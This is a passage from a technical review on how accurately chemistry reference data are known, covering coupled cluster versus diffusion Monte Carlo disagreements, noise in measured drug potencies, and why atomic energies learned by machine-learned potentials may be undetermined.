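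Twenty orbitals are also too few for a water molecule. In *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*, Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025) consider results for weak attractions between molecules reliable only with a set of orbitals at least as large as aug-cc-pVTZ. That set gives a single water molecule 92 orbitals and about 2.4×10¹⁵ configurations.

Even an exact solution of the equation would leave out relativity and treat the nuclei as infinitely heavy. Shepelenko, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *Water clusters beyond valence CCSD(T)*, estimated both effects for clusters of 20 water molecules. Relativity weakens the binding by about 0.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and the correction for the nuclei strengthens it by about 0.6 kcal/mol, so the two nearly cancel. For comparison, chemists usually call an error of 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy".

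### What each approximation leaves out

DFT works with the electron density instead of the configurations. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. There is an exact formula for the energy in terms of the density, but one of its terms, the exchange–correlation functional, is unknown. Chemists choose from many approximations to that term and often add a separate correction for dispersion, the attraction that arises when the electrons of neighbouring molecules fluctuate together. DFT takes little computing time, but it has no standard series of improvements that leads to the exact answer, so it is hard to tell from DFT alone how far off a result is.

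Coupled cluster theory does offer such a series. It starts from one configuration, Ψ₀, and adds others by moving electrons into empty orbitals:

$$\Psi=e^{\,T_1+T_2+T_3+\cdots}\,\Psi_0$$

*T₁* moves one electron, *T₂* moves two together, and so on. The exponential's expansion contains the term *T₂²*/2, which moves two separate pairs, so the method covers many four-electron moves without calculating *T₄*. With every *T* included, the result equals full configuration interaction. CCSD(T) solves for single and double moves (the S and D) and only estimates triple moves, which is why the T is in brackets.

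CCSD(T), which chemists often call the "gold standard", is accurate partly by luck. Shepelenko and colleagues explain that treating triples fully usually weakens binding, while including quadruples strengthens it. CCSD(T) leaves out both corrections, and they partly cancel. CCSDT, which treats triples fully but omits quadruples, is often less accurate even though it takes more computation.

Diffusion Monte Carlo takes a different route. It starts with a trial wavefunction Ψ_T and lets it evolve in imaginary time *τ*:

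$$\Psi=\lim_{\tau\to\infty}e^{-\tau(\hat H-E_T)}\,\Psi_T$$

Here *Ĥ* is the energy operator and *E_T* is an adjustable reference energy. Each component of the trial wavefunction shrinks at a rate that depends on its energy, and the lowest-energy component lasts longest. The computer simulates this with many random samples of the electrons' positions, copying samples where the energy is low and deleting them where it is high.

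The wavefunction of several electrons is positive in some regions and negative in others, and random samples can't represent negative amounts. The usual remedy is to take the nodes, the surfaces where the wavefunction is zero, from a simpler calculation such as DFT and keep them fixed. If these nodes are right, the energy is exact apart from statistical noise and a few smaller approximations. Running the calculation for longer doesn't remove the error caused by wrong nodes.

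The computing requirements for coupled cluster in this table come from *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (Jin, Hillenbrand and colleagues, 2026). The other rows give rough figures.

| Method | Main omission | Cost for system size *N* | Cost of doubling the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT, simpler forms | exact exchange–correlation functional | about *N*³ | 8 times |
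| Diffusion Monte Carlo | exact nodes | about *N*³ to *N*⁴ for a fixed statistical error | 8 to 16 times |
| CCSD(T) | part of the triples, all of *T₄* and above | *N*⁷ | 128 times |
| CCSDT(Q) | part of *T₄*, all of *T₅* and above | *N*⁹ | 512 times |
| CCSDTQ | *T₅* and above | *N*¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Full configuration interaction | nothing, for the chosen orbitals | exponential | 3 billion times in the water example |

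### A dispute between the two most trusted methods

CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo make such different approximations that agreement between them is good evidence that both are right. The usual test is the interaction energy of two molecules:

$$E_{int}=E_{AB}-E_A-E_B$$

A negative value means attraction. For small molecules the two methods agreed well, and many chemists expected this to continue for larger ones.

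Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2020), in *Interactions between Large Molecules*, compared CCSD(T) with diffusion Monte Carlo on eight complexes of 48 to 132 atoms, using well over a million processor hours. After allowing for error bars, the two methods agreed to within 0.5 kcal/mol on five of the complexes. They differed by at least 1.5 kcal/mol on two stacked molecules of coronene (a flat molecule of seven fused carbon rings) and by at least 2.9 kcal/mol on a DNA base pair lying on a larger flake of the same kind. They differed most, by at least 8 kcal/mol, on a buckyball (a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms) inside a carbon ring, where CCSD(T) gave −41.7 ± 1.7 kcal/mol and diffusion Monte Carlo gave −31.1 ± 0.7. A gap of 8 kcal/mol changes the predicted ratio of bound to unbound molecules at room temperature by a factor of about a million.

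Size alone can't explain why the methods disagreed, because they agreed on a complex of 112 atoms but not on the coronene pair, which has 72. The group also estimated the effects of the approximations in each method and found them about ten times too small to explain the largest gap.

Because diffusion Monte Carlo and CCSD(T) disagreed, it was impossible to tell which form of DFT was better. DFT came close to diffusion Monte Carlo with the MBD dispersion correction and close to CCSD(T) with the D4 correction. A chemist who had only one of the two references would have confidently chosen the correction that agreed with it.

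One suspected source of the discrepancy between CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo was the (T), which estimates the contribution of triple excitations. Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* that CCSD(T) overestimates how strongly some large molecules bind, because this estimate is too crude when electrons shift easily. In a metal, where electrons shift most easily, the estimate becomes infinite. Their modified method, CCSD(cT), includes some of the missing terms and gives weaker binding, closer to the diffusion Monte Carlo results.

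Overbinding by CCSD(T) can't fully explain its disagreement with diffusion Monte Carlo, though. Shi, Della Pia and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset*, ran diffusion Monte Carlo on 66 pairs of medium-sized molecules and compared the results with published CCSD(T) values. The average difference was only 0.21 kcal/mol, but CCSD(T) gave stronger binding than diffusion Monte Carlo where dispersion dominated and weaker binding for hydrogen bonds. The relative difference closely tracked the balance between electrostatic attraction and dispersion (R² = 0.78).

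That study also found small systems that clearly showed the problem. The largest difference, 0.8 kcal/mol, was for a pair of acetic acid molecules, which have 64 electrons in total, compared with 672 in the buckyball complex. With systems this small, researchers could now remove the approximations one at a time.

Lambie and colleagues did this for the acetic acid pair and for water bound to a small peptide-like molecule. In the coupled cluster calculations, they enlarged the orbital set, included the innermost electrons and estimated the effect of higher excitations in three different ways. None of these changed the acetic acid result by more than about 0.1 kcal/mol. In the Monte Carlo calculations, they improved the nodes with backflow, in which the position used for each electron shifts in response to all the others. The acetic acid result moved from −20.13 ± 0.06 to −19.65 ± 0.14 kcal/mol,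 which matches their best comparable coupled cluster value of −19.52. The water–peptide result also moved into agreement, so the old nodes had caused the disagreement in both cases. The energy calculation for the acetic acid pair, which has only 16 atoms, took 2.9 million processor hours, plus 1.2 million for tuning.

In April 2026, Nakano, Shi and colleagues reported a way to improve the nodes with less computation and tested it on 12 pairs of molecules (*Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*). For hydrogen bonds, the average gap to CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kcal/mol. For pairs held together by dispersion, the better nodes made almost no difference. The interaction energy of two benzene molecules changed from −2.40 to −2.33 kcal/mol, while CCSD(T) gives −2.70. The group concludes that the cause of the disagreement over dispersion is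 still unknown. Their method adjusts the nodes only in limited ways, so it could have missed an error that a more flexible wavefunction, such as a neural network, would remove.

The other way to make progress is to improve coupled cluster. Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, could not run CCSDT(Q) on the largest complexes, so they studied series of stacked molecules with one ring, two rings and so on. The interaction energy grows almost linearly along each series, so they could estimate the error of CCSD(T) for small members and extrapolate to large ones. Based on their earlier work with this approach, they put the difference between CCSD(T) and CCSDT(Q) for the buckyball complex at no more than 4.5%, or about 1.9 kcal/mol. The gap between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo is about 25%, or 10.6 kcal/mol between their central values.

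Their results for the coronene pair, together with values they collected from other groups, show where the methods stand. One kcal/mol is 4.184 kJ/mol.

| Method | Interaction energy of the coronene pair (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|
| CCSD(T) | −86.6 ± 0.8 |
| CCSDT(Q), estimated | −83.1 ± 1.3 |
| CCSD(cT) | −80.8 ± 2.1 |
| CCSDT, estimated | −79.1 ± 1.7 |
| Diffusion Monte Carlo, first study | −75.7 ± 3.3 |
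| Diffusion Monte Carlo, later study | −73.4 ± 0.1 |

Including full triples moves the coupled-cluster result towards diffusion Monte Carlo, and adding quadruples moves it about halfway back. This weakens the case for CCSD(cT), which approximates CCSDT and so may agree with diffusion Monte Carlo only because it also lacks the quadruples. CCSD(T) binds the coronene pair slightly too strongly by this measure, but correcting for that still leaves a gap of 7.4 kJ/mol to the first Monte Carlo value. Fishman and colleagues think the nodes are probably responsible for the rest.

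In November 2026, Shepelenko and colleagues also wrote that flaws in fixed-node Monte Carlo probably cause the problem. Jan Martin is an author of both papers, so this conclusion is not independent, and it is hard to reconcile with the dispersion results of Nakano and colleagues. On balance, the evidence favours a value closer to that of CCSD(T) for large stacked molecules, but nobody has yet found nodes that make diffusion Monte Carlo agree with such a value.

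The CCSDT(Q) figure for coronene is extrapolated, so a direct calculation would help. The new program by Jin and colleagues extends CCSDT(Q) to about 100 electrons in 450 orbitals, using roughly 3,000 processor cores. Earlier single-machine programs could handle about 20 to 30 electrons. The coronene pair has 216 electrons, not counting the innermost ones. If the amount of computation grows as the ninth power of system size, the coronene pair would need about a thousand times as much as the largest case the program can handle, and the buckyball complex nearly a million times as much.

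CCSD(T) is much more reliable for hydrogen-bonded systems. For the most stable cluster of six water molecules, Shepelenko and colleagues found that treating triples fully weakens the binding by 0.09 kcal/mol and adding quadruples strengthens it by 0.18, out of a total of nearly 49. The reliability of a CCSD(T) reference therefore depends on the molecules it describes.

### Measured and computed crystals

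Measuring the answer instead adds an error that is hard to estimate. These calculations describe two rigid molecules in a vacuum at absolute zero, while experiments include heat, movement and often a solvent. Researchers have to subtract these effects before comparing the two, and the subtraction introduces the error.

Molecular crystals include sugar and most solid drugs. Their lattice energy is the energy per molecule in the crystal minus that of a free molecule. Experimenters measure the heat needed to turn the crystal into vapour, then correct for thermal motion to get the lattice energy. In *Efficient first-principles modeling of complex molecular crystals at sub-chemical accuracy* (Shi, Herman and colleagues, 2026), the corrections came from machine-learned potentials trained on DFT. The "experimental" values therefore depend partly on the output of a neural network or similar model,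 which is the kind of model a researcher might want to explain.

Shi, Herman and colleagues computed lattice energies for 23 organic crystals with a form of CCSD(T) that splits the crystal into single molecules, pairs and triples of molecules. Their results differed from experiment by 3.4 kJ/mol on average, as did earlier diffusion Monte Carlo results, and the two sets of calculations differed from each other by 3.1 kJ/mol. The experimental uncertainty exceeds 4 kJ/mol for 21 of the 23 crystals, so comparing the calculations with experiment can't show which method is better. They therefore recommend benchmarking methods that need less computation against calculated values rather than measured ones.

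This uncertainty matters because many molecules can pack into several different crystals, called polymorphs, with nearly the same energy. In more than half of the pairs studied, the energies differ by less than 2 kJ/mol. Mistakes can be expensive, as when the drug rotigotine was recalled after a more stable polymorph appeared late in the drug's history.

Comparing two polymorphs is easier than finding the lattice energy of either, because the energy of the free molecule cancels and similar errors can cancel too. For polymorphs of the drugs rotigotine and axitinib and the compound ROY, Shi, Herman and colleagues matched the experimental energy differences to within 1 kJ/mol. For 13 forms of ice, the lattice energies they calculated differed from diffusion Monte Carlo results by 0.5 kJ/mol on average.

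DFT is less dependable, and its errors vary between materials. Common functionals miss the ice energies by up to 10 kJ/mol. One of them, revPBE-D3, has an average error of 0.5 kJ/mol for ice but 4.2 kJ/mol for the organic crystals. A researcher who tested it only on ice would be far too optimistic about the accuracy of a potential trained on its results for drug molecules.

### Potency measured twice

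Models that predict how strongly a compound acts on a protein usually learn from measurements. The most common is the IC50, the concentration that halves a biological response. Another is *K_i*, which describes how tightly the compound binds. Databases store both on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 0.3 is a factor of two and 1 is a factor of ten.

An IC50 depends on the conditions of the test, or assay, such as the temperature, the acidity and the concentration of whatever the compound competes with. Ideally, a model would learn from one consistent assay, but assays that cover many compounds are rare. Of more than 85,000 IC50 assays in ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements, over 60,000 have fewer than 10 compounds and only 54 have more than 500. Researchers therefore combine results from different assays. According to *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data*, this is the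 usual practice for models of hERG, a heart protein that drugs must avoid blocking.

Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, measured the noise from combining assays by comparing values for compounds that two assays had tested on the same protein. They first removed pairs with identical values, which were probably copies, and pairs exactly 3 log units apart, which probably came from confusing nanomolar with micromolar. Of the remaining IC50 pairs, 64% differed by more than a factor of two and 27% by more than a factor of ten.

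Next they accepted only assays whose recorded details matched, such as the organism, the cell type and the kind of test, which excluded almost 99% of the data. Agreement improved, but 48% of the remaining pairs still differed by more than a factor of two, the experimental error that chemists normally expect, and 13% differed by more than a factor of ten.

*K_i* values were just as noisy, although in theory they should agree better because they don't depend on the competing substance. Matching the assay details didn't help at first. Landrum and Riniker traced much of the noise to a group of assays on one enzyme, carbonic anhydrase I, that shared a corresponding author and gave inconsistent values for the same compounds. They could confirm this only by going back to the original papers. Anyone checking an explanation against the database could hardly notice such an error.

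Differences between compounds hold up better than single values. Suppose that the measured potency of compound *i* in assay *A* is

$$y_{iA}=t_i+b_A+e_{iA}$$

where *t_i* is the true potency, *b_A* is a shift that affects the whole assay and *e_{iA}* is random error. Subtracting two compounds in the same assay removes *b_A*. But the subtraction also brings in a second random error. If the shifts have variance *σ_b²* and the random errors *σ_e²*, comparing one compound across two assays gives a variance of 2*σ_b²* + 2*σ_e²*, and comparing a difference between two compounds across two assays gives 4*σ_e²*. In this simple model, pairs are less noisy only if the shifts between assays are larger than the random errors within them.

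Nelen, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Matched pairs demonstrate robustness against inter-assay variability*, found that pairs are indeed less noisy. They looked for pairs of structurally similar compounds that two assays had both tested, and asked whether the assays agreed on the difference in potency:

| | Single compounds | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agree within a factor of two, light filtering | 33–36% | 44–46% |
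| Differ by more than a factor of ten, light filtering | 27–30% | 12–15% |
| Agree within a factor of two, strict filtering | 42–52% | 66–79% |
| Differ by more than a factor of ten, strict filtering | 13–25% | 6–8% |

Each range covers IC50 and *K_i* values. The strict *K_i* figures exclude only the suspect carbonic anhydrase assays, but for the matched pairs Nelen and colleagues removed all carbonic anhydrase assays. Strict filtering again removed most of the data, reducing the number of IC50 pairs from 372,683 to 1,773.

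This result is useful for checking attributions because many of them are in effect claims about a difference, such as that a chlorine atom makes a compound more potent. Comparing the potency of a compound with and without the chlorine tests that claim more directly than measuring either compound alone. However, the pairs in this study only had to be similar, so many may differ by more than a single group.

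Data preparation can also hide noise before a model is trained. When several assays disagree about a molecule, the procedure in *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality* keeps the value from the assay with the lowest database number, which is probably the oldest. This is a reasonable way to get one label per molecule, but the label then depends partly on how the assays were numbered, and the training file no longer shows that the measurements conflicted.

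### How fine a claim can be confirmed

DFT consistently overestimates the stability of the red forms of ROY, a compound named for its red, orange and yellow crystals, relative to the yellow ones. A potential that learned perfectly from DFT would share this error, and a faithful explanation might trace the excess stability to particular contacts between molecules. The explanation would be true of the model and of the labels, but those contacts would not make red crystals stable in nature. At best, one can explain a model trained on DFT as an imitation of DFT.

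DFT is an excellent reference for checking whether an explanation is true of the label. It gives the same answer each time, apart from small numerical errors, and a researcher can run it on a distorted or altered molecule to see whether the label changes as the explanation predicts. Measured potencies come from experiments rather than calculations, but repeating an assay may give a different number, and researchers have to make an altered molecule before they can test it.

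A machine-learned potential trained on more accurate labels still imitates the method that produced them. Shi, Herman and colleagues adjusted a DFT functional to fit their CCSD(T) results, which nearly halved its error on the organic crystals, from 3.4 to 1.8 kJ/mol. They then used the adjusted functional to train machine-learned potentials, which should be more accurate than earlier ones. But if CCSD(T) binds certain stacked molecules too strongly, the functional and the potentials trained on it can have the same error, and comparing them with CCSD(T) would not reveal it.

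An explanation also can't be confirmed more precisely than its reference is known. Suppose an explainer assigns 1 kcal/mol of the attraction in the coronene pair to one of the rings. The best coupled cluster estimate and the first Monte Carlo value differ by 1.8 kcal/mol for the whole pair, so neither could confirm a claim of that size about a part, even if there were a unique way to divide the energy among the rings. Similarly, one matched pair is weak evidence for an attribution in which a chlorine atom doubles a compound's potency, because between a fifth and a third of even the strictly filtered pairs differ by more than a factor of two. Several pairs would be stronger evidence, provided their errors are independent.

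An inaccurate reference can still be good enough to test coarser claims. CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo disagree about how strongly the ring attracts the buckyball, but both give an attraction of more than 30 kcal/mol, so an explanation in which the ring repels it overall would be wrong according to either method. The reference only needs to be accurate for the particular quantity the explanation predicts. When that quantity is a difference between two similar crystals or compounds, its error can be much smaller than the error in either value alone.

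## Atomic energies: quantities with no single correct value

An exact solution of the Schrödinger equation would give the total attraction between two coronene molecules, but not each ring's share of it. Chemists use many such quantities, including the charge on an atom, the energy of a bond and the energy of one atom in a molecule. Their values depend on a rule for dividing up the molecule as well as on its physics. Most machine-learned potentials make such a division, because they predict an energy for each atom and add these energies to get the total.

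### Where one atom ends

In hydrogen fluoride, an exact calculation would give the electron density at every point. To get the charge on the hydrogen atom, a chemist must also decide which part of that density belongs to hydrogen. One option is to cut the molecule halfway between the nuclei. Another is the quantum theory of atoms in molecules (QTAIM), which puts the boundary where the density stops falling away from one nucleus and starts rising towards the other. The two boundaries give different charges, and no measurement can show which is right. To get the energy of each atom, the chemist must also decide how to divide energies that involve both atoms, such as the attraction between the hydrogen nucleus and the electrons around fluorine. Many schemes give half to each.

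Even whether two atoms are bonded can depend on the rule used to decide. Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *In the age of big data and AI*, discuss a family of crystals in which some compounds superconduct, apparently because their phosphorus atoms are not bonded to each other. In an earlier benchmark, all but one of the distance-based methods missed the bonds between metal atoms in several of these crystals. A method based on electronic structure found those bonds, but it was worse at locating the pressure at which phosphorus atoms start to bond, which a distance-based method got right. Al-Fahdi and colleagues conclude that chemists should ask which description of bonding is most useful for a given task, since none is uniquely correct.

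### The same molecules divided in different ways

*Decomposing Chemical Space* (Kjeldal and Eriksen, 2022) measures how much atomic energies depend on the rule used to calculate them. It applies three rules to QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules. All three are exact, meaning that the atomic energies add up to the molecule's DFT energy. Each atomic energy is given relative to a free atom, so a negative value means that joining the molecule stabilised the atom.

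| Scheme | How it assigns energy to atoms | Hydrogen atoms | Effect of adding diffuse orbitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | By the nucleus on which each atomic orbital is centred | Almost all negative | Large |
| PM/Mulliken | Divides localised molecular orbitals among atoms by a standard population count | Positive | Large |
| IBO/IAO | Same idea, with a population count based on a minimal set of free-atom orbitals | Positive | Very small |

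The schemes differ even in the sign of the energy they assign to hydrogen, so an explanation in which a hydrogen atom stabilises its molecule could be right under EDA and wrong under the other two.

The last column gives a reason to distrust two of the schemes. Their values change dramatically when diffuse orbitals are added, which makes them poor references. Diffuse orbitals spread far from their nucleus, and chemists add them to describe the outer electrons better. One centred on hydrogen can reach over a neighbouring carbon and help describe the carbon's electrons, but EDA still counts its energy as hydrogen's. Zamok and Eriksen (2024), in *Atomic Decompositions of Periodic Electronic-Structure Simulations*, also object that EDA values are largely predetermined and respond little to changes in the electronic structure.

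Kjeldal and Eriksen favour IBO/IAO, which comes from Eriksen's earlier work. Its stability is a real advantage. It also separates hydrogens by whether they are bonded to carbon, nitrogen or oxygen, as chemists would expect, but matching expectations only makes the scheme plausible. The group also trained neural networks on the atomic energies. This might be a more neutral test, since a sensible atomic energy should depend on an atom's surroundings in a regular way. Networks could learn IBO/IAO energies with either set of orbitals, but they learned almost nothing about hydrogen from PM/Mulliken energies. With few training molecules and no diffuse orbitals, however, EDA energies gave the best predictions of the three, even though EDA gives hydrogen energies the opposite sign.

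Stable schemes can disagree too. In *Transferability of atomic energies from alchemical decomposition*, Sahre, von Rudorff and colleagues (2023) compared IBO/IAO with two other schemes on 1,325 molecules. One, interacting quantum atoms (IQA), divides the energy using QTAIM boundaries. It failed on 224 of the molecules, where the electron density had a peak with no nucleus at its centre. The other, the alchemical scheme, starts from a uniform gas of electrons, gradually increases the nuclear charges, and assigns each atom the energy change due to its own nucleus. Carbon atom energies spanned 138 kcal/mol in the alchemical scheme, 277 in IQA and 863 in IBO/IAO.

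In all three schemes, carbon had its lowest average energy when bonded to three hydrogens and another carbon, and its highest when fluorines replaced the hydrogens. But the schemes differed in which substitutions changed the energy most. In the alchemical scheme, a carbon's energy changed more when carbons replaced its hydrogen neighbours than when nitrogen or oxygen replaced a carbon neighbour. The reverse was true in IQA and IBO/IAO. An attribution method that ranks a carbon atom's neighbours by importance could therefore match one of these references and contradict another.

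### What a potential learns from totals

A machine-learned potential of the usual kind computes

$$E=\sum_i E_i(\text{surroundings of atom } i)$$

where the surroundings extend to a fixed cutoff, often 0.6 or 0.7 nanometres. Reading the values *E_i* out of the trained network is easy. The difficulty is in knowing whether they mean anything, because DFT normally supplies only the total energy and the forces.

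Suppose that every training structure is a slab of silicon with *N_b* atoms in its interior and *N_s* at its surfaces. A network could raise the energy of every interior atom by *c* and lower that of every surface atom by *cN_b/N_s*. The change in the total is

$$N_b\,c-N_s\,\frac{cN_b}{N_s}=0$$

The forces don't change either, because they depend only on how the total energy varies as atoms move. Training therefore can't correct the error, whatever the value of *c*.

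Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Atomic energy mapping of neural network potential*, found this error in networks they trained on simulations of a 128-atom silicon slab at several temperatures. At 100 kelvin, the typical error in the total energy was 0.3 meV per atom (1 meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, or about 0.023 kcal/mol). But the average atomic energy was wrong by −108 meV in the interior and +76 meV at the surface. These errors cancel if there are about seven interior atoms for every ten surface atoms.

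The group needed reference energies for the interior and surface atoms of the slab. Interior atoms have nearly the same surroundings as atoms in a perfect crystal, so they should have the same energy as those atoms. Subtracting that energy for every interior atom from the slab's total DFT energy leaves the total for the surface atoms, which is divided by their number to give the average.

The errors shrank as the temperature of the training simulations rose, and at 1,000 kelvin they were about as small as the error in the total energy, which had grown to 3 meV per atom. Cold atoms barely move, so interior and surface surroundings form two separate groups, and the network can shift the energies of one group relative to the other. At high temperatures, vibrations produce intermediate surroundings that connect the groups, which makes it harder for the network to shift them without increasing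 the error in the total.

Yoo and colleagues' other example is a perfect crystal, which has no surface. They trained networks on 350 snapshots of 64 silicon atoms at 1,000 kelvin, all at the same volume. The error in the total energy was only 0.9 meV per atom, on the training snapshots and on 150 others. They then used the networks to predict the energy of a motionless crystal, slightly compressed or stretched. The prediction was right at the training volume, but the errors at other volumes were far larger than 0.9 meV.

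The networks had seen similar surroundings before, because vibration constantly squeezes some atoms together and pulls others apart. But in a box of fixed volume, any expansion in one place requires compression in another. If *v_i* is the volume around atom *i* and *v₀* is the average, a network can add *a(v_i − v₀)* to every atomic energy:

$$\sum_i a\,(v_i-v_0)=a\,(V-Nv_0)=0$$

The sum is zero for every training snapshot, so *a* can take any value. In a crystal stretched evenly to a volume *v* per atom, however, every atom has the same error, *a(v − v₀)*, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. The slope of the energy–volume curve is therefore arbitrary. With the wrong slope, a simulated crystal would expand or contract when it should be at equilibrium.

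The networks reproduced the slope and curvature reasonably well once the group let the volume vary during the training simulations. The group also suggests training on the stress, which measures how the energy changes with the size of the box.

### Points where every definition agrees

Yoo and colleagues call the perfect crystal an invariant point. All its atoms have identical surroundings, so each must have an equal share of the total energy under any scheme for dividing it. Stretching or compressing the crystal evenly gives more such points.

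This lets us separate a harmless difference in definition from a mistake. Suppose two assignments differ by *d_i* for atom *i*. If these differences sum to zero in every possible structure, both assignments predict the same energies and forces everywhere, and choosing between them is a matter of convention. For example, one might split the energy between two neighbours equally, while the other gives more to the neighbour with more crowded surroundings. In a perfect crystal of *N* atoms, all the *d_i* have the same value *d*, so *Nd* = 0 and *d* must be zero. Two valid definitions therefore can't disagree at an invariant point.

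The silicon errors are different because they cancel only in structures like those used for training. When the proportions change, they cause wrong predictions. To calculate a surface energy, for instance, researchers take the energy of a slab and subtract the energy of the same number of atoms in a perfect crystal. With an error of −108 meV per crystal atom, the amount subtracted for 128 atoms would be wrong by nearly 14 eV, even if the slab's energy was right.

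The group recommends keeping invariant points out of the training data, at least at first, and using them as a test. Training on a perfect crystal would quickly correct the value for that crystal but would not guarantee correct values in other surroundings. In one case, they trained a network on a cluster of 239 silicon atoms and monitored the atomic energies in a slab that was not in the training data. The error in the total energy stopped improving after about 100 passes through the data, but the atomic energies kept improving for much longer, so a researcher who monitored only the total would have stopped training too early. After 200 passes, predicted surface energies for three kinds of silicon surface were within 20% of DFT, and with enough further training they were within 8%.

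Invariant points are much rarer outside pure elements. In benzene, symmetry gives the six carbon atoms equal energies and the six hydrogen atoms equal energies, but it doesn't fix how the total is divided between carbon and hydrogen. For most molecules, researchers therefore need another way to tell which atomic energies the data determine.

### Local prediction rigidity

Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*, propose a measure called local prediction rigidity (LPR). The idea is to force the energy of one atom away from its predicted value by a small amount *ε*, let all the model's weights readjust, and see how much worse the model fits its training data. If the fit hardly suffers, the data did not determine that atom's energy. In symbols,

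$$\Delta\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{LPR}_k\,\epsilon^2,\qquad \mathrm{LPR}_k=\frac{1}{\phi_k^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\phi_k}$$

Here Δ𝓛 is the increase in the training error, *φ_k* describes how the energy of atom *k* responds to each weight, and *H* describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. The formula gives the result directly, without retraining the model.

A simple example is a model with only two adjustable numbers, the energy *b* of an interior atom and the energy *s* of a surface atom. If the only training structure has one of each, raising *b* by *ε* and lowering *s* by *ε* leaves the fit unchanged, so both rigidities are zero. Suppose a perfect crystal, represented by one interior atom, is added to the training data. Changing *b* by *ε* now worsens the fit to the crystal and raises the loss by *ε*²/2, so the rigidity of *b* is 1. If *s* changes by *ε* instead,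 the best response is to move *b* by −*ε*/2, which leaves an error of *ε*/2 in both structures and raises the loss by *ε*²/4, so the rigidity of *s* is ½. The crystal therefore helps to fix the energy of surface atoms even though it contains none.

The same is true of real training sets. Amorphous carbon contains some atoms with three neighbours, as in graphite, and some with four, as in diamond. When Chong and colleagues used only structures with equal numbers of both, the division of energy between them was largely arbitrary. Replacing one training structure with a diamond crystal raised the rigidity of both kinds of atom. For gallium arsenide, using structures with equal numbers of gallium and arsenic atoms left the division almost completely undetermined. Adding structures with other proportions, or of one pure element, constrained it much more.

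A large structure can add little information to a training set. Chong, Bigi and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry*, identified the least certain atom in a simulated liquid of 13,824 carbon atoms. Adding the whole liquid to the training set raised that atom's rigidity by less than 0.2%, because one total energy only weakly constrains the energy of any one of so many atoms. Adding ten small periodic structures built around the atom's surroundings raised it by 7.7%, and their reference calculations would take far less computing time.

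Rigidity is easy to calculate exactly for simple models, but it has to be approximated for neural networks. The 2024 study approximates it using only the network's last layer, and tests this on three kinds of network, including MACE, a widely used design for machine-learned potentials. For each kind, the researchers trained ten more networks on different subsets of the data. Atomic energies with high rigidity varied little across these networks, while those with low rigidity varied more. In the earlier study, a neural network and a simpler type of model also agreed more closely about the atoms whose energies were rigid in both.

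The same calculation works for other parts of a prediction. In one test, the researchers trained a model with separate short-range and long-range parts on pairs of water molecules. When both parts could describe nearby atoms, their rigidity was low, and the model's typical error for a single water molecule was 939 meV. Removing the overlap raised the rigidity by seven orders of magnitude and cut the error to 7.6 meV. A poorly determined division can therefore cause large errors on new systems, even when the total is accurate for every training example.

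High rigidity doesn't make an atomic energy correct, though. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) points out that these measures depend on the structures in the dataset and not on the values the model has to predict. Replacing all the DFT energies with random numbers would leave a linear model's rigidities unchanged. A stronger penalty on large weights can also raise rigidity while making predictions less accurate. The measure is most useful for ruling explanations out. If an atom's energy has low rigidity, a chemist shouldn't interpret it, even if it looks sensible.

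### Comparing a network with one theory

A researcher can choose one definition and treat it as the ground truth, instead of looking for values on which all definitions agree. Uhlig, Tovey and Holm (2024) did this with QTAIM in *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials*. They used DFT to simulate liquid argon, liquid krypton and an equal mixture of the two, with 108 atoms in each simulation, and trained networks of many sizes on the total energies alone.

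A full QTAIM calculation would have been too demanding for these liquids, so they calculated only the electrostatic energy inside each atom's QTAIM boundary. For whole liquids, the electrostatic part of the total energy rose and fell with the rest, and a straight line related the two to within about 0.3 meV per atom. The shortcut assumes that this relationship also holds for single atoms.

Networks of every size predicted the total energies well. The atomic energies from narrow networks, with roughly 12 to 100 units in a layer, correlated reasonably well with the QTAIM ones, but those from much wider networks showed little correlation. All the networks did worse on the mixture. Narrow networks trained on the pure liquids also transferred better to the mixture, and vice versa. Uhlig and colleagues argue that a network with less freedom has to learn a more physical division of the energy, and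 that this helps it to transfer.

The transfer result doesn't depend on QTAIM, because total energies are well defined. But the claim that narrow networks found the correct atomic energies does depend on it, and another scheme might rank the networks differently. Atoms in liquid argon all have similar surroundings, so the correlation depends on small differences between them. The comparison by Sahre and colleagues shows that which differences matter can depend on the scheme. The correlation is also unaffected by any constant offset between the two sets of energies. Testing the same networks on perfect crystals of argon and krypton would avoid having to choose a scheme.

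Two studies of Allegro, a potential that adds up energies for pairs of atoms, show how much the verdict can depend on the reference. *Beyond Scaling* (Hattori, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) trained Allegro on the energies and forces of molecules and compared its pair energies with published bond dissociation energies, the energies needed to break bonds. The two agreed well, and the model distinguished single, double and triple bonds without being given any information about bonds. *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms* (Shimamura and Nomura, 2026), by two researchers from the earlier study, used IQA as the reference instead. Because IQA has an energy for each atom as well as each pair, they added atomic energies to the model. Trained on total energies and forces alone, this model was about as accurate as ordinary Allegro,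 but its atomic energies differed from IQA's by 12.3 eV on average and its pair energies by 4.6 eV.

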